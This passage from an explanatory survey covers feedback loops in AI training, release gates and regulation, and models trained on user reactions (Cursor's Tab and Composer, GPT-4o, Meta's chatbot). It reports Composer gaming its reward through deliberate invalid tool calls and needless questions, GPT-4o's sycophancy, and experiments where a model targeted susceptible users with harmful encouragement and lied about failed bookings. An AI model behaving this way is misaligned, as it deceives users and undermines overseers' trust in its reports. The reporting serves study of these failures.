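Ferbach and colleagues studied one model that learns only from its own selected outputs, sometimes with real data added. A model trained on web data may also learn from other models' outputs. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyse two models that train on mixtures of real data, each other's outputs and human-selected outputs. They show that both models settle into a stable state if the share of real data is large enough. They then examine how adding a little more human-selected material to one model's training set affects that state.

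More selection always helps a single model in the long run, but when two models train on each other's output, it can help less, or even make a model's users like its output less than before. This happens because the change in one model comes back to it through the other. Suppose one model writes captions for pictures and the other draws pictures from captions. Users of the first prefer short captions, so it learns to leave out details. The second model trains on these captions and starts to draw vaguer pictures. When the captioning model trains on those pictures, it gets worse at describing a detailed photograph, which its users care about.

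Zhang and colleagues separate the direct effect of selection on a model from its indirect effect through the other model, and identify when the indirect effect outweighs the direct one. In their experiments, too, more selection didn't always improve a model. The analysis applies to small changes near a stable state, so it shows that selection can backfire but not how often. That possibility is still a problem for a company that relies on its own users to keep a model on course, because the company may not know which other models' outputs are in its training data.

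All of these results assume that people's preferences stay the same. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, drop this assumption. They describe both outputs and preferences as lists of numbers, so that users like outputs whose features match their preferences. After every round, the preferences move towards the average features of what the model now produces:

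new preferences = (1 − β) × old preferences + β × average features of the new model's outputs

Here β is the speed at which users adapt, and has nothing to do with the KL penalty.

Suppose a news generator writes 60 per cent of its headlines in a dramatic style and 40 per cent in a plain one, and its readers begin with no preference. The first round of selection changes nothing. But the readers have now seen more dramatic headlines than plain ones, and they come to like the dramatic style slightly better. They select more dramatic headlines, the next model writes more of them, and the preference grows. If the process continues without outside data, the plain style disappears. If the generator had started with 60 per cent plain headlines, the dramatic style would have disappeared instead.

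Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". They prove that any possible output can become the only survivor if it starts with a large enough lead and users already lean towards it. Users end up fully satisfied in each case. High final approval is therefore no evidence that the model gave users what they originally wanted, since they would have approved of a different outcome just as much.

The remedy is again outside data. If a large enough share of every training set comes from a fixed reference collection, the model and its users reach the same final state wherever they began. Whoever assembles the collection therefore has a great deal of power. Wei and colleagues propose a method for choosing a collection that preserves a given amount of variety at the lowest cost.

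The drift is an assumption, but Wei and colleagues support it by citing experiments in which people who wrote with a biased AI assistant changed their opinions on the topic. Nobody knows whether preferences in general follow the paper's simple formula, or how large β is.

### Writing the scoring rule

Because selecting outputs by hand is slow, people often write a rule and let a program apply it. NELL had such a rule for deciding which candidates became beliefs. It accepted a candidate if one of its four components was more than 90 per cent confident, or if several components proposed it with less confidence. For the component that looked for phrases, the confidence was

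1 − 0.5ᶜ

where c is the number of accepted phrases that had picked out the candidate. Three phrases gave 87.5 per cent and four gave 93.75 per cent, so a candidate with four phrases needed no other support.

A rule like this can block whole classes of error at once. Carlson and colleagues specified which of NELL's categories exclude each other, so the system would not accept something as a city if it had already classified it as an athlete. This exclusion rule applied to every candidate, however many there were, whereas the people in the project reviewed only the general rules.

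But a scoring rule also accepts anything that scores well for the wrong reason. NELL had correctly classified cookies as baked goods. It then found web pages saying that cookies "are enabled in" a browser, and treated "X are enabled in" as evidence that X is a baked good. The pattern made "persistent cookies", a kind of file that websites store on a computer, a candidate baked good. A second component, which used spelling, supported this because the phrase ends in "cookies". NELL accepted the classification because two components supported it, and this version of NELL never withdrew a belief.

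Requiring agreement works well when the components make unrelated mistakes. If two components each accept 10 per cent of false candidates, both will accept only 1 per cent of them. But here the same word had misled both components. More than half of NELL's beliefs had support from several components, so related mistakes could lead it to accept many false beliefs.

Anyone who saw "persistent cookies" would have rejected it, but the people who wrote the rule had to anticipate the problem without seeing it. Similarly, the engineers who decide how much blocks and likes count in X's feed don't see which posts rank highest under their formula until the system has found them.

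### Approving the update

The last gate is the decision whether to deploy the updated model. It can stop a bad version regardless of what went wrong earlier, provided somebody notices the problem. But rejecting a version doesn't undo what it has learned. AlphaGo Zero's latest network went on training even after it lost a promotion match. A release test catches only the faults it was designed to detect, so a faulty version can pass, as happened with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days in 2025.

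The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical software products before companies can sell them, and a company normally needs another review if it makes a significant change. This works poorly for software that its makers want to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed companies to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the product. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new application.

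The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The agency asks for a description of the planned changes, an assessment of their benefits and risks, and a protocol for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing the new version.

Suppose a program looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might let the company retrain it on images from new brands of scanner, and release the new version if it finds at least 95 per cent of the bleeds in a test set without raising more false alarms than before. The company couldn't release a version that finds 94 per cent. It also couldn't release a version that has learned to detect tumours as well, however good it is, because the plan has to stay within the product's existing use and detecting tumours would be a new one.

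Under such a plan, FDA staff approve the conditions for release, and the company applies them to each version. The release gate in effect becomes another scoring rule, with the same weakness. A new version that is worse at finding bleeds in children will pass if the test set contains only adults.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as programs that screen job applicants. The provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any substantial modification. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after going on sale. If the provider determined a change in advance and documented it at the first assessment, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification.

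Article 15(4) requires providers of the same systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. A hiring program that learns from the careers of people it recommended would run this risk, since it gets no data on the people it turned down.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed purposes such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

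Both articles single out systems that keep learning after release, whether or not they train on their own outputs. A hiring program that adjusts itself after each of a recruiter's decisions falls under Article 15(4)'s rule on feedback loops, although all its feedback comes from a person. The rule does not cover a program that trained on a million of its own judgments and then went on sale with fixed weights, although its errors could have compounded throughout training. The Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including those on accuracy and data, would still apply to that program.

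Advance plans also work best for predictable changes. The maker of the brain scan program knows which scanners hospitals are buying. The developer of a general language model may not know which abilities the next round of training will bring, and can't write a test for an ability that nobody expects.

### How much can people check?

In its first 67 days, NELL added about 3,600 beliefs a day. If a person needed five seconds to check each one, a day's beliefs would take five hours. Carlson and colleagues planned to give NELL 10 to 15 minutes of human attention a day, enough to check at most 5 per cent of the new beliefs at that speed.

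"Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning" suggested having NELL ask people about the phrases it was unsure of. Rejecting "X are enabled in" takes a few seconds and prevents every false belief the phrase would have produced. People can therefore control much more by reviewing what generates a system's outputs than by reviewing the outputs. But this works only if the system asks about the right phrases, and NELL's worst errors might be ones it was sure about.

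Reviewing whole models raises the same difficulty. The maker of one coding assistant has released a new version every five hours. If a careful expert review takes a week, experts can examine only about one in 34 versions released at that pace, and users will have moved on to later versions by the time each review ends.

Automatic tests can keep up, but the small losses they allow can add up. Suppose the developer compares each version with the one before and accepts a loss of up to 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, because differences that small are usually noise. A hundred versions in a row could each lose 0.1 points and pass, leaving the assistant 10 points worse after three weeks. Also comparing each version with a fixed earlier one would catch this, but not a decline in something the tests don't measure, such as whether the assistant's code is easy for people to read.

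Sterrett recounts that Alan Turing, while designing an electronic computer in 1945, wrote that computing would be enormously faster without the "human brake", the delay whenever a machine leaves a step to its operators. By 1947, when he was thinking about machines that learn, he argued that they must have contact with human beings in order to adapt to their standards. These two aims conflict, so a developer with a five-hour cycle must either slow down so that people can examine each version or keep its speed and have them examine a sample.

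### What the laboratories say people still decide

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, so their staff have to decide which parts of the research to keep doing themselves. Outsiders learn about this mostly from the companies' own statements.

Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 essay in which Anthropic reported that, as of May, its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software. The essay said the remaining bottleneck was choosing which research problems matter. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

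OpenAI made a similar claim in a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*. The company said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that "people still set our research priorities". This claim is also based on the company's own measurements.

If these accounts are right, people have given up much of the work of producing and checking candidates but still choose the tasks. Chen and colleagues, who use Anthropic's essay as a frame for their survey and not as evidence, argue that choosing a direction involves both verifying whether a piece of research succeeded and deciding what deserves evaluation in the first place. Better evaluators can help with verification, but they don't determine what is worth evaluating.

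How much control this leaves people depends on where the options come from. A research manager who funds one of ten proposals written by a model has set the priority. Much like the Midjourney user with four pictures, though, the manager can reject any proposal but can't choose one the model didn't offer.

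## Language models trained on their users' reactions

A programmer with an AI coding assistant is in much the same position as that research manager. The company Cursor makes a code editor and trains its models on how programmers react to the models' suggestions. The models write every candidate, as in self-training, but the verdicts come from outside, as in online learning. (SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).)

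### Cursor Tab

Tab is a model that predicts a programmer's next change to the code. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described in 2025 how it learns:

1. The programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and Tab predicts what they will do next.
2. If Tab is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion.
3. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key, or carries on without it.
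4. Cursor turns that decision into a reward.
5. An update makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely and behaviour that earned a low one less likely.
6. Cursor releases the new version to its users, and the process starts again.

One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so 25 to 33 million arrive during each round.

Bad suggestions distract people, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub's Copilot, a rival assistant, used a separate small model for this in 2022, which blocked any suggestion that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor trained Tab itself to hold back. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, then

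expected reward for showing = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 per cent chance has an average reward of −0.15. The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Engineers who wanted a threshold of 40 per cent could use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 instead. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size.

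The update uses a policy gradient, a method that estimates how to change a model's parameters to raise its average reward:

slope of average reward = average of (reward × slope of ln(probability of what the model did))

Suppose a single number z sets the chance that Tab shows a suggestion in a given situation, through the S-shaped logistic curve. The chance is now 60 per cent, so the second slope for a shown suggestion is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 1, each acceptance raises z by 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 and each rejection lowers it by 0.1, so one acceptance offsets three rejections. If users accept one of ten suggestions in a batch, z falls by 0.6 and the chance of showing the next one drops to about 45 per cent.

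Tab gets only bandit feedback, because users can respond only to suggestions that the editor shows. Its behaviour is partly random, so it still shows some doubtful suggestions and keeps learning about them.

The formula holds only if the data come from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can take the next step. STaR, by contrast, could complete all its training rounds in a laboratory. Cursor calls its method "online" reinforcement learning, and it is online in both senses, because the data are on-policy and arrive in a continuing stream from outside.

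According to Cursor, the new Tab model makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accept a 28 per cent higher share of them. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, users accept almost exactly as many suggestions as before. The gain is in the suggestions they no longer have to reject. If the old model's accept rate was 30 per cent, which is an invented figure, the change looks like this:

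| | Shown | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| New model | 79 | 30 | 49 |

These are Cursor's own results, published without the underlying accept rates or a margin of error. The company also doesn't say whether the two models differed in other ways.

### Composer

Composer does larger jobs. A programmer describes a task in words, and Composer reads files, edits them and runs commands. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding sessions, but a simulation can't fully reproduce the person giving the instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor also trains Composer on real users' reactions.

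Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and runs automatic tests on the result. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

One of the tests is CursorBench, which the company built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the test's instructions are often short and ambiguous, as real ones are, and that a solution can require hundreds of lines of changes.

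Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

If the first figure is a relative change and 80 of every 100 edits stayed in the code before, about 82 do now. Cursor doesn't give the starting values, the number of users or the length of the test, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reported change is noise.

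### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

While Cursor was training Composer on its users' reactions, the model found two ways to game its reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never got a negative reward for them.

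Suppose Composer gets a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, and completes a hard task one time in five. A real attempt then gets an average reward of −0.6, while a broken tool call gets no reward because Cursor discards the example. Training could make broken calls more common without ever rewarding one. Penalties make real attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

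The second problem was that part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward didn't limit them, and Cursor reports that the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply without a change. Its engineers noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

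Tab's reward has the same feature, since showing nothing earns zero. In Tab, this does what the engineers want, because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. But when a programmer asks Composer to fix a bug and it asks an unnecessary question instead, the bug remains unfixed.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward gaming is a bigger risk with real users, because the model can exploit any fault in how the company collects and scores their reactions. But they argue that real users also make gaming easier to detect. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done will notice, so each attempt in effect alerts the company to a fault.

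Their two examples support this only in part. Users may well have disliked the broken calls, but their reactions couldn't correct the model while Cursor was discarding those examples. In the second case, engineers found the fault by watching the editing rate. Companies can also use monitoring to catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file, and monitoring tools detected this.

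One clear advantage of training on real sessions is that there is no fake environment for the model to detect. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes detect a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Training on real sessions doesn't help with faults that users can't see, though. If Composer writes code with a security hole and nobody notices, the edit stays in the code and looks like a success.

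### The GPT-4o update

People who ask a chatbot for advice often cannot test it the way a programmer can test code by running it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trained the update on several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

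OpenAI hasn't published the weights of these signals, but an example shows how such a shift can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9 respectively.

| Weight of user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall once the users' ratings make up more than a third of the total, although neither signal's score for either answer has changed.

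Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations and a small A/B test both gave good results. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the update was one of several candidates and that people in the test preferred it and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said it felt off. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh this impression against the favourable results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

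OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users quickly complained, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. In one sense, real users did expose the problem, as Cursor's argument would predict, but they did so through public complaints after release. The ratings used in the reward and the A/B test had both favoured the update. An A/B test offers little protection if it measures the same kind of approval that the model has learned to win.

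The complaints also led OpenAI to withdraw only the more extreme version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company went back to a late-March update that was sycophantic too, and kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding.

### Singling out susceptible users

A model can also flatter some users and not others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in simulations before the GPT-4o episode, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on the approval of simulated users. Another copy of the same model generated most of the users' messages and ratings.

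In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation such as taking drugs. Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning that they approved of answers that encouraged the harmful behaviour, while the rest approved of good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged the harmful behaviour only in their conversations, still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

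Neither group would expose a model like this, because the gameable users approve of what they get and the others never see it. Spot checks could easily miss it too, since 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of including no gameable user. Even a small share of users can be a lot of people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given sample.

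In another setting, a booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to tell them that their booking had gone through. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.

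The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so the experiments can't show how common such users are. The models were small by today's standards, though the harmful behaviour also appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models may be more prone to it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that larger models tend to be more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what a user believes.

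### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later tested this kind of training at Meta, on real users of the company's chatbot. It used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets this reaction, so the researchers first trained a reward model to predict which replies would get it. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted Love, and gave each version at least a million prompts from users.

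| Weight on predicted Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, even when the user hadn't finished.

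The goodbyes can explain little of the 28 per cent increase in hearts. If they still attracted twice the average number, the extra 2.1 per cent of replies with "bye" would have added only about 2 per cent to the total. Han and colleagues found that the chatbot's tone had become more cheerful, and that the biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users rewarded the change as a whole, so the researchers could not tell from the hearts that the chatbot was becoming less helpful. They learned that from a separate reward model trained on the judgments of expert annotators. They also looked at the results by topic, but not at whether the chatbot treated susceptible users differently.

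### Rewarding what happens later

After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people soon tire of. But people given the update in the A/B test had also been more likely to come back daily, so a reward for returning could have favoured the same update.

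In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) found something similar with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. They built a model that predicts 39 things a user might do next, such as agreeing, complaining, gaining an insight or returning within a given number of days. They used different combinations of these predictions to choose among Ash's possible replies to simulated users.

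When the researchers chose replies only for how much users would agree, they got 95 per cent of the gain in predicted return visits that their best-balanced combination produced. But users wrote shorter messages. They also showed fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues attributed to users revealing less about themselves rather than feeling better. Rewarding long messages instead drew people into dwelling on their problems.

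A combination of 26 signals avoided both faults in the simulations. In a live test, a model trained on a combined reward also kept more users in the long run. The company ran that test on its own product, and return visits don't show that people's mental health improved.

### Where these systems fit

Taken apart into the five parts of a learning loop, Tab and Composer look like this:

| Part | Tab and Composer | Typical of |
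|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Users' code and requests | Either |
| Candidates | The model's own suggestions and edits | Self-training |
| Evaluator | Users' reactions, converted into rewards by Cursor | Online learning |
| Update | A change to the weights every few hours | Either |
| Gate | For Composer, automatic tests before each release | Either |

When a programmer accepts a suggestion from Tab, it becomes part of the code that Tab works on next, so the model's inputs gradually include more of its own past outputs. A ranking system's choices similarly shape its later data.

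A bigger difference is that a language model writes the candidates itself. X's feed can promote a flattering post only if somebody has published one, but GPT-4o could write new flattery for every user. A model that writes freely can also find weaknesses in a reward that the reward's designers never considered. Zhu and colleagues' combined reward worked well for picking the best of several replies, but when they trained a model directly on it with GRPO, the model's replies grew from 116 to 253 words and the extra text added little.

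The evaluator is closest to that of online learning when each user's reaction goes directly into the reward, as it does for Tab. Meta instead trained its chatbot on a reward model's predictions of what users would love, so the chatbot could learn from replies no user had seen. The outside signal still came from users, but it was fixed when Meta collected the data, and the chatbot could exploit the reward model's mistakes without any user reacting.

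The gate for new versions of Composer is largely automatic, and Cursor doesn't mention a person approving each one. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's method in which the whole loop runs automatically and sends new weights back to the live service. The paper suggests starting with users who have agreed to try new models.

OpenAI now promises to block a release over problems such as sycophancy or deception even when the A/B results look good, and to give more weight to the impressions of people who try the model by hand. Cursor's staff mostly intervene at points other than the release decision, by writing the tests and the reward in advance and by changing the reward when monitoring turns up a problem. They noticed through monitoring, not because a test had stopped a release, that Composer was asking questions more and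 more often.
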